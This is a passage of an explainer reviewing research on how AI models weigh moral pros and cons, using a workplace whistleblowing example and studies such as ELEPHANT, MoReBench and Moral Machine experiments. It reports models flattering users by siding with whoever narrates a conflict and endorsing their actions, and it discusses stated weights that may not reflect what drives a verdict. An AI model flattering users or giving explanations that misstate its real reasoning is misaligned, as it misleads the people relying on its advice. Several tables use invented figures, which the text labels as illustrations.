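The preference for doing nothing isn't always a mistake. Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and a model that gives some weight to that view will advise against acting more often than a strict utilitarian would. The tendency to say "no" can't be defended this way, because it depends on how the question is worded rather than on the case itself.

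These studies tested decisions and advice, not tables with magnitudes, so the effect of the bias towards "no" on a table has to be inferred. One simple assumption is that it inflates every magnitude in the cons column, whatever the question. The table below applies this assumption to Ana's case, using an invented inflation of 70%.

| Question | Pull towards "no" | Pros | Cons | Net score | Verdict |
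|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should Ana report him? | None | 9.4 | 5.9 | +3.5 | Report him |
| Should Ana keep quiet? | None | 5.9 | 9.4 | −3.5 | Report him |
| Should Ana report him? | Cons × 1.7 | 9.4 | 10.0 | −0.6 | Don't report him |
| Should Ana keep quiet? | Cons × 1.7 | 5.9 | 16.0 | −10.1 | Don't keep quiet |

With this bias, the model advises Ana against reporting her colleague and also against keeping quiet. Each table of pros and cons looks reasonable by itself, so a user who asks only one of the two questions would not notice the contradiction.

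If the pull multiplies the cons by $k$, the verdict on an action that deserves a "yes" flips once $k$ exceeds $P/C$. For Ana, the cons would have to be inflated by about 60%. If her totals had been 9.4 and 8.5, 11% would have been enough. So the pull is most likely to change the verdict in close cases. The model can also flip the verdict by adding a few weak cons or giving the existing ones more confidence, since both raise the cons' total.

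Asking both questions also makes it possible to correct for the pull. Under this assumption, the two net scores are $P - kC$ and $C - kP$. Their sum is $(1-k)(P+C)$, which is negative whenever the pull is present. Subtracting the second from the first gives $(1+k)(P-C)$, which always has the same sign as the true net score. In Ana's case, −0.6 minus −10.1 is +9.5, which favors reporting him.

The mirrored question doesn't reveal omission bias, however, because reporting is the action in both versions. A model that inflates the reasons against acting will give too much weight to job, loyalty and retaliation whether they appear as cons of reporting or as pros of keeping quiet. The net scores are −0.6 for reporting and +0.6 for keeping quiet, so they add up to zero even though the model advises silence both times.

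A user can test for omission bias by changing the case so that doing nothing produces the report. In one such version, the accounting software has already flagged the claims and will send them to the finance department on Friday unless Ana clears the flag. If the model advises Ana to let that report go ahead but not to make one herself, the difference comes from whether she has to act. The user can then decide whether that distinction deserves so much weight in this case.

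### Siding with whoever tells the story

Ana narrates all of these versions. Her colleague might tell a different story, about an employer that takes months to pay expenses and a co-worker who has never liked him.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models side with whoever describes a conflict. It used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had sided with the writer of each post, and GPT-4o retold each one from the other person's point of view. Eleven models then had to label the narrator of each version either "at fault" or "not at fault". On average, they cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. Cheng and colleagues call this moral sycophancy, meaning that the model affirms the user's side of a conflict, whichever side that is.

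One strength of the design is that it can show whether a model clears both parties. A model that clears someone whom the forum blamed may simply have different moral standards from the forum, but different standards would normally still favour one party over the other, so they don't easily explain why a model clears both.

A general reluctance to blame anyone would also explain this result. A model that replied "not at fault" at random 69% of the time, regardless of the story, would clear both narrators in 48% of pairs. The test needs a third version of each story, told by a neutral observer, to distinguish reluctance to blame from siding with the user. Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting prompts in the third person as one of several remedies, and report mixed results for the remedies overall.

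Retelling a story can also change the case. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the retelling, the mother asks about a "much-needed night" out with her co-workers. Someone could reasonably decide that neither is at fault. The forum has a separate verdict for this, but the models could only choose between two labels.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on 1,000 of the pairs with newer models: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used each model through both its consumer app and its API, the connection that developers and most researchers use. The rate of moral sycophancy differed significantly between app and API for all four models. ChatGPT cleared both narrators 24 percentage points more often in the app,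 but DeepSeek did so less often in the app (43.0%) than through the API (82.3%).

Random variation can't explain gaps this large. When Klem and Peters ran each pair three times in the apps, 91.4% of the classifications were the same every time. They suggest that the companies' hidden instructions for their apps may encourage warmth, but they couldn't identify the cause. A published sycophancy rate may therefore be a poor guide to the app that Ana has open, even when the model has the same name.

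Models that reason at length before answering may do better. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project that audited the benchmark, found less moral sycophancy in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

*ELEPHANT* also scored single replies to 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Models offered emotional validation in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, compared with 60%. The validation figure is poor evidence of one-sidedness, because a model can tell Ana that her worry is understandable and still list every reason to keep quiet. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark for sycophancy over several turns of conversation, criticises these single-reply scores for counting warmth as sycophancy and describes the paired stories as a more direct test.

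Accepting the user's framing is a bigger problem for a list. If Ana writes that her colleague "steals from the company" and the model accepts this as fact, it won't list the possibility that she has misread the claims. Explicit approval of the user's actions matters too. Cheng (2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, including when users themselves mentioned manipulation.

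Users can also state an opinion along with the story. In *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, models moved most consistently towards the user's moral rating when that rating was negative. When users rated an act very positively, the models moved only weakly towards that rating or moved away from it. So if Ana hints that reporting a colleague would be shabby, her hint may add more to the cons than a hint of strong approval would add to the pros.

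This makes the combined effect hard to predict. Siding with the narrator should favour the option Ana seems to prefer, while the pull towards "no" works against the option she asks about. If she asks whether to report him and clearly wants to, the two biases oppose each other. In *ELEPHANT* they may have worked together, because the flattering answer to "Was I in the wrong?" is "no". Making the models reply with labels may have weakened the pull towards "no", but the researchers could rule it out by also asking "Was I in the right?".

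Both biases may come from the same stage of training. Cheung and colleagues point to fine-tuning for chatbot use, and Cheng and colleagues found that the preference data used at that stage reward socially sycophantic replies.

### Leaning towards one moral theory

A list can also favour one side because the model is better at producing one kind of reason. *MoReBench* includes a separate set of 150 cases, 30 for each of five ethical theories. The instructions specified which theory the models should apply, and experts wrote criteria based on that theory alone.

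| Theory | What makes an act right | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | It follows rules that everyone could act on | 65.9% | Not given in the main text |
| Act utilitarianism (Bentham) | It produces the most happiness | 64.8% | Not given in the main text |
| Virtue ethics (Aristotle) | A person of good character would do it | 58.0% | 27.9% and 74.7% |
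| Contractarianism (Gauthier) | It follows rules that self-interested people would agree to | 56.7% | 27.3% and 72.2% |
| Contractualism (Scanlon) | It follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject | Not given in the main text | 41.3% and 72.0% |

Chiu and colleagues describe the pattern as partiality towards utilitarian and Kantian reasoning. They suggest that it arises because these theories are more common in academic writing, or because training on human preferences favours them.

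The scores support a weaker claim, because they measure how well the models applied a theory when told to, not whether they prefer it when left alone. The cases also differed from theory to theory. The significance test accounted for differences between models but treated each model's average for a theory as one result, so it can't show whether the 30 virtue-ethics cases happened to be harder. The lowest score in each of the last three rows belongs to a Gemini model. If these scores come from thinking traces, part of the wide range may reflect how Google summarises its models' traces.

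Even so, a gap of seven to nine points would matter to someone like Ana. If models are worse at finding considerations about character, her list may leave out how staying silent for years would affect her honesty, or whether a decent colleague would speak to him privately first.

Philosophy Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Benedict Brady, comes closer to measuring what models do when nobody tells them which ethical theory to use. It gives models 100 everyday scenarios, such as one in which a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline, and classifies their responses as more duty-based or more outcome-based. Three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score the responses by majority vote.

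According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Anthropic's recent Claude models were the most duty-based. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of requests that would have violated a duty. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most outcome-based of the leading models and carried out requests that others refused. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly avoided moral language and relied heavily on what the user wanted.

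A model that refuses to hand over customer data may still give outcomes a lot of weight. Its developer may have trained it to follow strict rules when it acts for users, and the same model might list every good outcome if someone asked for pros and cons. But it's reasonable to expect some of that strictness to carry over to its lists. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Anthropic asks for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than ordinary human ones. A Claude model that applied this standard to people as well might give the honesty entry on Ana's list an 8 where another company's model gives it a 5.

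The way a user introduces a question can also shift the balance. Instructions that favoured duties made the models' responses much more sceptical of arguments from good outcomes, while instructions that favoured outcomes had a weaker effect in the other direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most. A user who begins by insisting on rules may therefore distort the list more than one who insists that only results matter.

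### A narrow range of values

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the values that models and people mention when they explain a moral judgement. They took posts from the same Reddit forum, had a model rewrite them so they no longer looked like forum posts, and kept 1,618 dilemmas with about 32 human judgements each. Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had, calling the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable and giving a reason.

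The models matched people well when people agreed with one another. When people split almost evenly, the share of "acceptable" answers from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. If people were split exactly 50–50, a gap of that size would mean that a model gave the same answer about 84% of the time. That answer was usually "acceptable".

That lean towards approval fits with *ELEPHANT*, and "no" wasn't the lenient answer here, so a tendency to answer "no" is unlikely to fully explain either result. But a model that repeatedly gives the same verdict isn't necessarily one-sided. A judge who always finds narrowly for the defendant may still set out the other side's case in full.

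The reasons are better evidence of what a list would contain. Russo and colleagues used Kaleido to extract the values in them, then sorted those values into 60 groups. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appeared in both top tens, so the models were repeating popular considerations rather than raising strange ones. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The values that people raised relatively more often included communication, inclusivity and child welfare.

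Citing autonomy heavily could favour the narrator, since the person asking is usually the one whose freedom to choose is at issue. In a dispute about whether a father may move abroad for work, autonomy supports going, while child welfare may well support staying. A model that cites autonomy four times as often as people do will tend to list the reasons on the narrator's side first.

However, Russo and colleagues compared each model with a crowd. Thirty-two commenters together will raise more values than any one of them would alone, so the narrow range doesn't show that a model is worse than a thoughtful friend. The models were also justifying a verdict, and might have named more values if the prompt had asked for a full list. Prompting does seem to widen the range. When Russo and colleagues gave models a sample of the values people tend to raise on the topic, the diversity of values rose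 by 13.1% and agreement with human judgements improved by 64.3%.

### Even tables for uneven cases

There is less evidence of false balance. Chiu and colleagues noticed that, in their thinking traces, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. Opus's traces met 32.3% of the criteria for a helpful outcome and Sonnet's met 39.2%, both well below the average for all 14 models. In one trace, Opus only noted that it should give a balanced analysis covering several ethical frameworks, while a small Qwen model went straight to possible solutions and their consequences.

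This is clearer evidence of a lack of practical advice than of false balance. The researchers chose dilemmas in which both options were defensible, so a compromise may be the right answer. A note about giving a balanced analysis could also be a plan for the final answer. The Gemini models did as badly or worse on the same criteria, at 27.0% to 34.9%.

Clear-cut cases make a better test. *ELEPHANT* includes 2,000 posts in which forum readers had agreed that the writer was at fault. The models protected the writer's self-image 46 percentage points more than human commenters did, averaged over the paper's measures of validation, softened guidance and acceptance of the writer's framing. In Klem and Peters's test on 1,000 of these posts, all four models they tested softened their criticism more in the apps than through the API, with a difference of 31 percentage points for Claude. When one user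 had made fun of a boyfriend for not knowing a television programme, Gemini said the user was not at fault and added a tiny warning that depended on how harsh the mockery had been.

The scores have the weakness that *FIGS* identifies, since a tactful reply can still be clear about who was wrong. Soft wording therefore doesn't imply an even table. Kaleido's clean record on extreme situations is some evidence on the other side, but Kaleido can leave one column empty, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for pros and cons has already told it to fill both. A direct test would ask chat models for full tables on a set of clear cases and measure how far $b$ falls short of 1 or −1.

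In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of even-handedness that ask their models questions from opposing political positions and compare the replies. This resembles the flipped stories in *ELEPHANT*, but the tests cover political topics, where the companies want a model to treat both sides alike. A good result therefore doesn't show that a model would be fair to Ana's colleague, who is absent from the conversation and has no political position to represent. It also wouldn't reveal false balance, since a model shouldn't treat both sides alike when the colleague has emptied the pension fund.

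## What do the magnitudes measure, and can they be added up?

A list can be fair to both sides and still mislead if its weights aren't on a scale that can be added up. On Ana's list, the model gave the loss of her colleague's job a weight of 6 and her loyalty to him a weight of 3. Adding these weights counts the job loss as exactly twice as important, but they may indicate only that it matters more.

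### Rankings, intervals and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how far someone can change the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale shows only order, like the places in a race. An interval scale also has meaningful gaps between numbers but an arbitrary zero, like degrees Celsius. A ratio scale has meaningful gaps and a true zero, like kilograms, so it makes sense to say one thing weighs twice as much as another.

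| Scale | Changes that lose no information | Effect on Ana's net score of +3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Changing the 6 to a 14 gives −0.5 |
| Interval | Adding the same number to every magnitude, or multiplying them all by a positive number | Adding 10 to each gives +10.5 |
| Ratio | Multiplying every magnitude by the same positive number | Doubling each gives +7.0, and the sign never changes |

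If the magnitudes are only a ranking, the job could be labelled 14 instead of 6, because it would still be the weightiest factor. But with that change, the totals favor Ana keeping quiet. From a ranking, she can tell that honesty outranks loyalty, but not whether it outweighs loyalty and retaliation together.

With an interval scale, Ana could compare averages. Weighted by confidence, her pros average about 4.1 and her cons about 3.7, and adding 10 to every magnitude leaves that gap unchanged. Averages don't help much with a moral question, though, because ten serious harms have the same average as one. Totals depend on where the scale's zero is. Adding a positive constant to every magnitude raises the total more for the side with more total confidence, which is usually the side with more entries. Ana's total confidence is 2.3 for the pros and 1.6 for the cons.

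The net score therefore needs a ratio scale, on which 0 means that a factor doesn't matter and twice the number means twice the weight. A user who asks for "a magnitude from 1 to 10" hasn't told the model to use such a scale.

### Giving the numbers a unit

A reference harm, such as losing one month's pay, can supply the unit. If that harm counts as 1, a score of 6 for losing the job means that it is as bad as losing six months' pay, and anyone who knows the colleague's prospects can dispute that. US government agencies do something similar when they value preventing a death at around $10 million, so that preventing five deaths counts for $50 million. The method works best for harms of similar kinds. It's hard to say how many months' lost pay would be as bad as an act of dishonesty, and a model that gives a figure may not have actually compared the two.

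Another approach is to compare the factors two at a time. Thomas Saaty developed the best-known version, the analytic hierarchy process, in the 1970s. For each pair, the judge says how many times as important one factor is as the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). If the job is twice as important as honesty, and honesty is three times as important as loyalty, the job should be six times as important as loyalty. The weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

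Suppose the model says that the job is only twice as important as loyalty. The three answers no longer fit together, so the method looks for the best compromise. It puts the ratios in a square table (a matrix) and takes the weights from its principal eigenvector, which here gives 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17. The consistency ratio measures how badly the answers clash:

$$CR = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{(n-1)\,RI}$$

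Here $n$ is the number of factors and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals $n$ when the answers are perfectly consistent and is higher otherwise. $RI$ is the average value of $(\lambda_{\max}-n)/(n-1)$ for tables of random answers, about 0.58 for three factors. Ana's example has a $\lambda_{\max}$ of about 3.14 and a ratio of 0.12, just above Saaty's usual limit of 0.10. If the model had rated loyalty twice as important as the job, the ratio would be 0.63.

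If a user tries this with a chat model, asking about each pair in a separate conversation keeps the model from working out the third answer from the other two. The scale also stops at 9, so if one harm is five times as bad as a second, which is five times as bad as a third, it can't record that the first is 25 times as bad as the third. And a low ratio shows only that the answers are consistent with one another, which they could be even if the model rated retaliation above everything else.

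Kilov and colleagues' task, dividing 100 points among the relevant features, also requires something like a ratio scale. But their raters judged which division looked better, and that judgment doesn't test whether 20 points meant twice as much as 10.

Zhu and Lazar's data should allow a direct comparison of human and model weights, because their models and philosophers chose from the same weights, between −3 and +3. They don't report how often the two agreed, but they print five example pairs of matching criteria with both weights. In three pairs the weights are equal, and in two the model's is one point higher. For instance, the philosopher gave +1 to the legal risks of retracting a scientific paper and the model gave +2. Five pairs are too few to show a pattern, especially since Zhu and Lazar chose them to show answers that met the model's criterion but not the human's.

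These weights also differ from magnitudes because they measure how much a good answer needs to mention a point, not how much the point should count in the decision. A good answer to Ana might have to mention retaliation even if retaliation should hardly affect what she does.

### Estimating weights from choices

Researchers can also ignore the numbers that a model states and estimate its effective weights from what it chooses. The usual method is conjoint analysis, which market researchers use to find out what buyers care about. For Ana's case it would work like this:

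1. Choose the features to vary, such as the sum taken, whether the colleague would lose his job, and whether a junior employee is under suspicion.
2. Create many versions of the case by combining the features at random, so that no feature tends to appear with another.
3. Ask the model for a decision on each version.
4. For each feature, compare how often the model recommends reporting when the feature is present and when it is absent.

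The difference is the feature's average marginal component effect, or AMCE. If the model recommends reporting in 80% of versions where the job is safe and 50% where it is at risk, the risk to the job has an AMCE of −0.3. The other features balance out because the researchers combined them at random.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, applied this method to 52 models. The original Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. Each model chose between two outcomes in 5,000 to 50,000 such scenarios, which varied the victims' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, among other things. An AMCE of 0.6 for species means that the model saves the humans 80% of the time and the pets 20%.

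| Preference | AMCE for people | AMCE for GPT-4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | Over 0.9 |
| Larger group over smaller | 0.6 | Over 0.9 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The human figures vary slightly within the paper (e.g. 0.3 or 0.4 for obeying the law), so small gaps between models and humans mean little. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto describe the larger gaps as excessive emphasis on certain principles, but the human figures average many people who disagree, whereas each model is one respondent answering thousands of times. If 80% of people always saved the humans and 20% always saved the pets, the human AMCE would be 0.6 even though each person was consistent. An AMCE above 0.9 therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 gives human lives more weight than a typical person does.

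A user can't assume that an effective weight measured on one version of a model holds for the next. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers (−0.7), but a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly (+0.7). GPT-3.5's preference for law-abiding people fell from 0.7 to about zero after March 2023. Larger open models' preferences were generally closer to people's, but newer models weren't reliably closer than older ones. Even these reversals are somewhat uncertain, since Oh and Demberg found that relabelling the two cases can change the answers.

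Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, objected that Moral Machine scenarios vary one factor at a time, which makes it hard to see how a model weighs several factors against each other. They described a car with failed brakes that must either hit a barrier and kill its passengers or hit pedestrians. For both passengers and pedestrians, they varied the number of people, the share of young people, the share of women and the risk of death, with three levels for each. They also varied whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The combinations give $3^8 \times 2 = 13{,}122$ scenarios.

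Of the five models, Mistral-Large and GPT-4o mini saved the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo nearly always did. Only GPT-4 varied its choices enough for the researchers to estimate weights. The other models may have given some weight to age or numbers, but too little to change their choices often. Researchers would also be unable to estimate a model's weights in Ana's case if it recommended reporting in every version.

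For GPT-4, Xu and colleagues fitted a logit model, which treats the log-odds of a choice as a weighted sum of the features:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_k$$

Here $P$ is the probability of saving the passengers, $x_k$ is a feature and $\beta_k$ is its weight. Making all the passengers young instead of none adds 2.19, and making them all women instead of men adds 1.16, so the change in age counts for nearly twice as much. Ratios like this come closer to magnitudes than AMCEs do, because they can exceed 1. But making all the pedestrians young subtracts 0.60. Youth affected GPT-4's choices over three times as much among passengers as among pedestrians, so no single magnitude for "the victims are young" would describe both.

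Xu and colleagues also report that the number of passengers affected GPT-4's choices and the number of pedestrians did not. But their equation also includes each group's expected deaths, which is its number of people multiplied by its risk. With the terms combined, one more passenger at 40% risk adds about 0.63 and one more pedestrian at 60% risk subtracts about 0.55, so the two effects are nearly equal in size. They also describe GPT-4 as saving the passengers, under certain conditions, when the pedestrians are law-abiding. That would be a strange preference, and a reversed label in the analysis seems more likely.

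### Does one set of weights explain the choices?

A model may have no stable weights to estimate. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested 39 models for stable weights using a method called a priced survey. Each model first rated its agreement with five statements from 0 to 5, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or that it is acceptable to risk harming a few people to save many. It then went through 160 rounds, choosing one of 100 ready-made sets of five ratings in each.

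The sets in a round all satisfied a constraint under which moving one rating left less room to move the others. The amount of room each move used up changed between rounds. Because the available sets overlapped across rounds, contradictory choices could be detected. Suppose a model picks set A when set B satisfied the constraint with room to spare, and later picks B when A satisfied the constraint with room to spare. No utility function, meaning a fixed rule that scores each set and picks the highest, can explain both choices. The test Seror used also detects longer cycles of this kind.

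Seror scored each model's consistency, with 1 meaning no contradictions, and compared the score with those of 1,000 simulated respondents who chose at random. Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95% of the simulated respondents. About two would do so by luck if they all chose at random, so some models probably had partly stable preferences. But the lowest score among those seven was 0.33. Seror notes that a menu of only 100 sets may leave out the answer a model would prefer, which would make the model look less consistent than it is.

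Seror also estimated how much importance each of the seven models gave to the five statements. The weights were roughly equal, and the preferred ratings were near the middle of the scale. Choices made almost at random would probably look similar, because the design treats the five statements alike. Seror treats these estimates as secondary for a related reason: no model was fully consistent. In any case, the weights measure how firmly a model keeps to its preferred rating of a statement, not how much weight it gives honesty in a case like Ana's.

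### Objections to adding moral factors

Some objections would remain even if a model had stable weights on a perfect ratio scale. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan criticised the common practice of comparing two cases that differ in one factor, such as killing versus letting die, to decide whether that factor matters in general. Philosophers who argue this way assume that each factor adds a fixed amount whatever else is true. Kagan replied that factors may combine in other ways, for example by multiplying, so that one factor can strengthen or cancel another.

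In Ana's case, the job loss should weigh more if her colleague is innocent, because it would be a serious injustice, than if he is guilty and partly brought it on himself. A separate line for guilt wouldn't capture this, because guilt changes the weight of the job loss line. The formula could include an extra term for each pair of factors, but six factors make 15 pairs, and groups of three can interact too.

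Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), arguing that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. In one of his examples, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason for me to return it to you, but not if I find out that you stole it from the library. Similarly, Ana's loyalty may count for nothing if her colleague wants her to keep quiet while a junior employee takes the blame.

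Dancy's view doesn't rule out the format, because a model can write new magnitudes for every case. Like Ross's view, though, Dancy's does count against reusing a 5 for honesty in another case. Kagan's objection also affects anyone who edits a table, because changing one fact may require changing several magnitudes. Someone can always find numbers that fit a judgement they have already made, but then the sum adds nothing to the judgement.

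Rights are also hard to represent as magnitudes. Robert Nozick called them "side constraints", meaning limits on what people may do to bring about good results. Sweeney's two levels guarantee that nothing outweighs a right, but a very large magnitude can't, and it can dominate the total even when confidence is low. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) considers an agent that divides its confidence among several ethical theories, one of which scores an act at −1,000 because it might kill someone. If Ana's list included a right with a magnitude of 1,000 and a confidence level of 0.01, the product would be 10, which is more than all her pros together. Checking for violated rights before adding anything avoids this, but like Sweeney's levels, it needs a cut-off for small probabilities.

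Some values may not be comparable on any one scale, as Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose Ana can't say whether honesty or her colleague's livelihood matters more. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly stronger reason to be honest would decide it. If she would still be torn with that stronger reason, they aren't equal, and no pair of numbers describes how they compare. Ranges are more accurate here. If honesty could be anything from 2 to 8 and the job anything from 4 to 9, the net score runs from −0.4 to +6.9, so the +3.5 in her table looked more decisive than it was.

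### Counting the same harm twice

Counting overlapping harms separately can change the verdict even if adding magnitudes is legitimate. Suppose the model lists two more cons beside the job loss: hardship for the colleague's family (magnitude 5, confidence level 0.5) and damage to his reputation (4, 0.5). The cons rise from 5.9 to 10.4 and the net score falls from +3.5 to −1.0, so the verdict in Ana's table changes to keeping quiet.

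But much of the harm of losing a job is harm to the person's family and reputation. If the 6 for the job already covered that harm, the new table counts it twice. The three harms would probably happen together, but expected harms can be added even when they have a common cause, as long as each magnitude covers a separate part of the harm.

Ana can separate the parts by asking how much losing the job would matter if the colleague's family were fine and his reputation survived. If she says 2, the cons total 8.4 and the net score is +1.0, which again favours reporting. Deleting the family's line would be worse if the original 6 covered only the colleague, because his children did nothing wrong and their hardship belongs on the list.

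Asking for at least 20 considerations makes double counting more likely, because longer lists tend to overlap more. Software that removes entries with similar wording won't necessarily help, since "job loss" and "family hardship" are worded differently even when the same event causes both. It is safer to group the factors by the event that causes them before giving any of them a number.

### When crude sums beat judgement

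The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave a reason to add up considerations even when their weights are poor. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he reviewed predictions such as psychiatric diagnoses and students' grades. Simple sums often predicted better than people who had the same information, even when every predictor had the same weight. In one comparison, people's predictions of graduate students' grades correlated with the real grades at about 0.33, while an equally weighted sum correlated at about 0.60.

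Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which factors to consider and knowing whether each counts for or against an outcome, but bad at combining them. This seems to suit a structured moral analysis, in which a model could pick the factors and leave the rest to arithmetic. As a small test, setting every magnitude in Ana's list to 1 gives a net score of +0.7 and leaves the verdict unchanged.

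Dawes could show that the sums were better by comparing them with the eventual grades. No such outcome will show whether Ana should have reported her colleague, though events may show whether he lost his job. Human verdicts are a possible substitute, but crude sums have a mixed record of matching those verdicts, as Kaleido's plain sum showed.

Dawes's sums also had advantages that a model's table lacks. They used the same predictors in the same way for everyone, which removed the inconsistency of human judges. A chat model that chooses new factors and magnitudes for each question reintroduces that inconsistency. Equal weights work best when the predictors mostly point the same way, as good grades and good test scores do, but the factors in a moral dilemma conflict. And if Dancy is right, we can't always know in advance whether a factor counts for or against an action. So Dawes's results support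 using sums for the forecasts within an analysis, such as the risk of dismissal, much more than for the verdict.

### Leaving the weighing to a fixed procedure

Some researchers have built systems that weigh every case in the same way. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, which advises on medical dilemmas such as whether to continue treatment. It uses three of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. Staff enter the patient's condition and wishes as numbers, and METHAD returns a number between 0 (against the treatment) and 1 (in favour).

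METHAD does its weighing with a fuzzy cognitive map. This is a network of points, each with a value, joined by arrows with positive or negative weights. In a common version, the map updates each point from the points that have arrows leading to it:

$$A_i^{(t+1)} = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ji} A_j^{(t)}\Big)$$

Here $A_i^{(t)}$ is the value of point $i$ at step $t$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the arrow from point $j$ to point $i$, and $f$ keeps the result within a fixed range. The map repeats the update, usually until the values settle, and one point gives the recommendation. Because factors can influence one another, a map can represent some of the interactions that Kagan described. But its weights stay the same from case to case, so Dancy's objection still applies.

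Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, set METHAD's weights with a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of weights, keeps those that perform best, and combines and alters them to make new ones. The weights were meant to reproduce answers from the project's own medical ethicists, and the finished map matched those answers "fairly well". The weights therefore have a clear meaning, as the numbers that best reproduce one team's judgements, but they can't show whether those judgements were right.

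Factors also have to be chosen before they can be weighed, and even perfect weights can't make up for something left out. *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) compares METHAD with the ADC model, which divides a moral judgement into the agent, the deed and the consequences.

*Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares ChatGPT with METHAD, which uses a fuzzy cognitive map. Both approach medical dilemmas through Beauchamp and Childress's principles, but they differ in their inputs and outputs, in how easily users can interpret them, and in the kinds of mistakes they make. Meier, who helped to build METHAD, concludes that an ideal adviser would combine the two. A natural way to combine them would be for the language model to turn a patient's story into METHAD's inputs and for the map to do the weighing.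 The inputs would then need checking, because an error in reading the story would carry over into the recommendation.

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) uses a language model for the inputs and a fixed rule for the weighing. The model judges the possible actions from five ethical viewpoints: consequences, duties, virtue, care and social justice. Under each viewpoint, every action gets a belief value, which measures how strongly that viewpoint favours it. The rule combines these values into a score for each action, and the researchers use the scores to train a separate AI agent.

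Dubey and colleagues wanted a rule that handles disagreement better than a vote or an average, so they borrowed a method that engineers use to combine readings from several sensors. The method measures how much each viewpoint differs from the others, gives less weight to those that differ more, and combines the adjusted values with Dempster's rule. In the simplest case, that rule multiplies the belief values for each action and rescales the results to add up to 1.

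Applied to Ana's choice, the rule can make weak opinions look strong. If all five viewpoints give reporting a 0.6 and silence a 0.4, an average leaves reporting at 0.6. Dempster's rule gives

$$\frac{0.6^5}{0.6^5 + 0.4^5} \approx 0.88$$

That increase makes sense for five independent sensors that all detect the same fault, but it's harder to justify for five viewpoints from the same language model, which may lean towards reporting in all of them for the same reason.

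Giving less weight to a viewpoint because it disagrees with the others is also questionable in ethics. If only the duty-based viewpoint strongly opposes an act, the rule weakens its objection because the others don't share it. This prevents one extreme theory from deciding everything, but it may also suppress the only objection based on a violated right. Dubey and colleagues report that the method was more consistent than other ways of combining the values, but consistency doesn't show whether the dissenting viewpoint deserved less weight.

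*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole models. It merges several models' moral scores, each between 0 and 1, into a consensus that accounts for each model's estimated reliability, then adjusts the models whose scores consistently differ from it. Some models' scores differed substantially from the consensus, which may reflect different moral views, different uses of the scale, or both. Two models could rank every act in the same order and still appear to disagree if one of them rarely gave a score above 0.7.

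## Do the stated weights match what drives the model's verdict?

The methods for combining scores all accept the model's numbers as given. If a chat model wrote its table to justify a verdict it had already reached, the 6 beside the colleague's job may not have influenced the advice.

Ana can check by comparing the stated weights with effective weights. The model first fills in the table once. It then decides a few hundred versions of the case, as in a conjoint analysis, in fresh conversations where it can't see the table. These invented results show what a mismatch might look like.

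| Fact added to the case | Side | Stated magnitude | Change in how often the model recommends reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money is still being taken | Pro | 4 | +10 points |
| A junior employee is under suspicion | Pro | 3 | +40 points |
| His job is at risk | Con | 6 | −5 points |
| He is an old friend | Con | 3 | −30 points |
| He is likely to retaliate | Con | 2 | −10 points |

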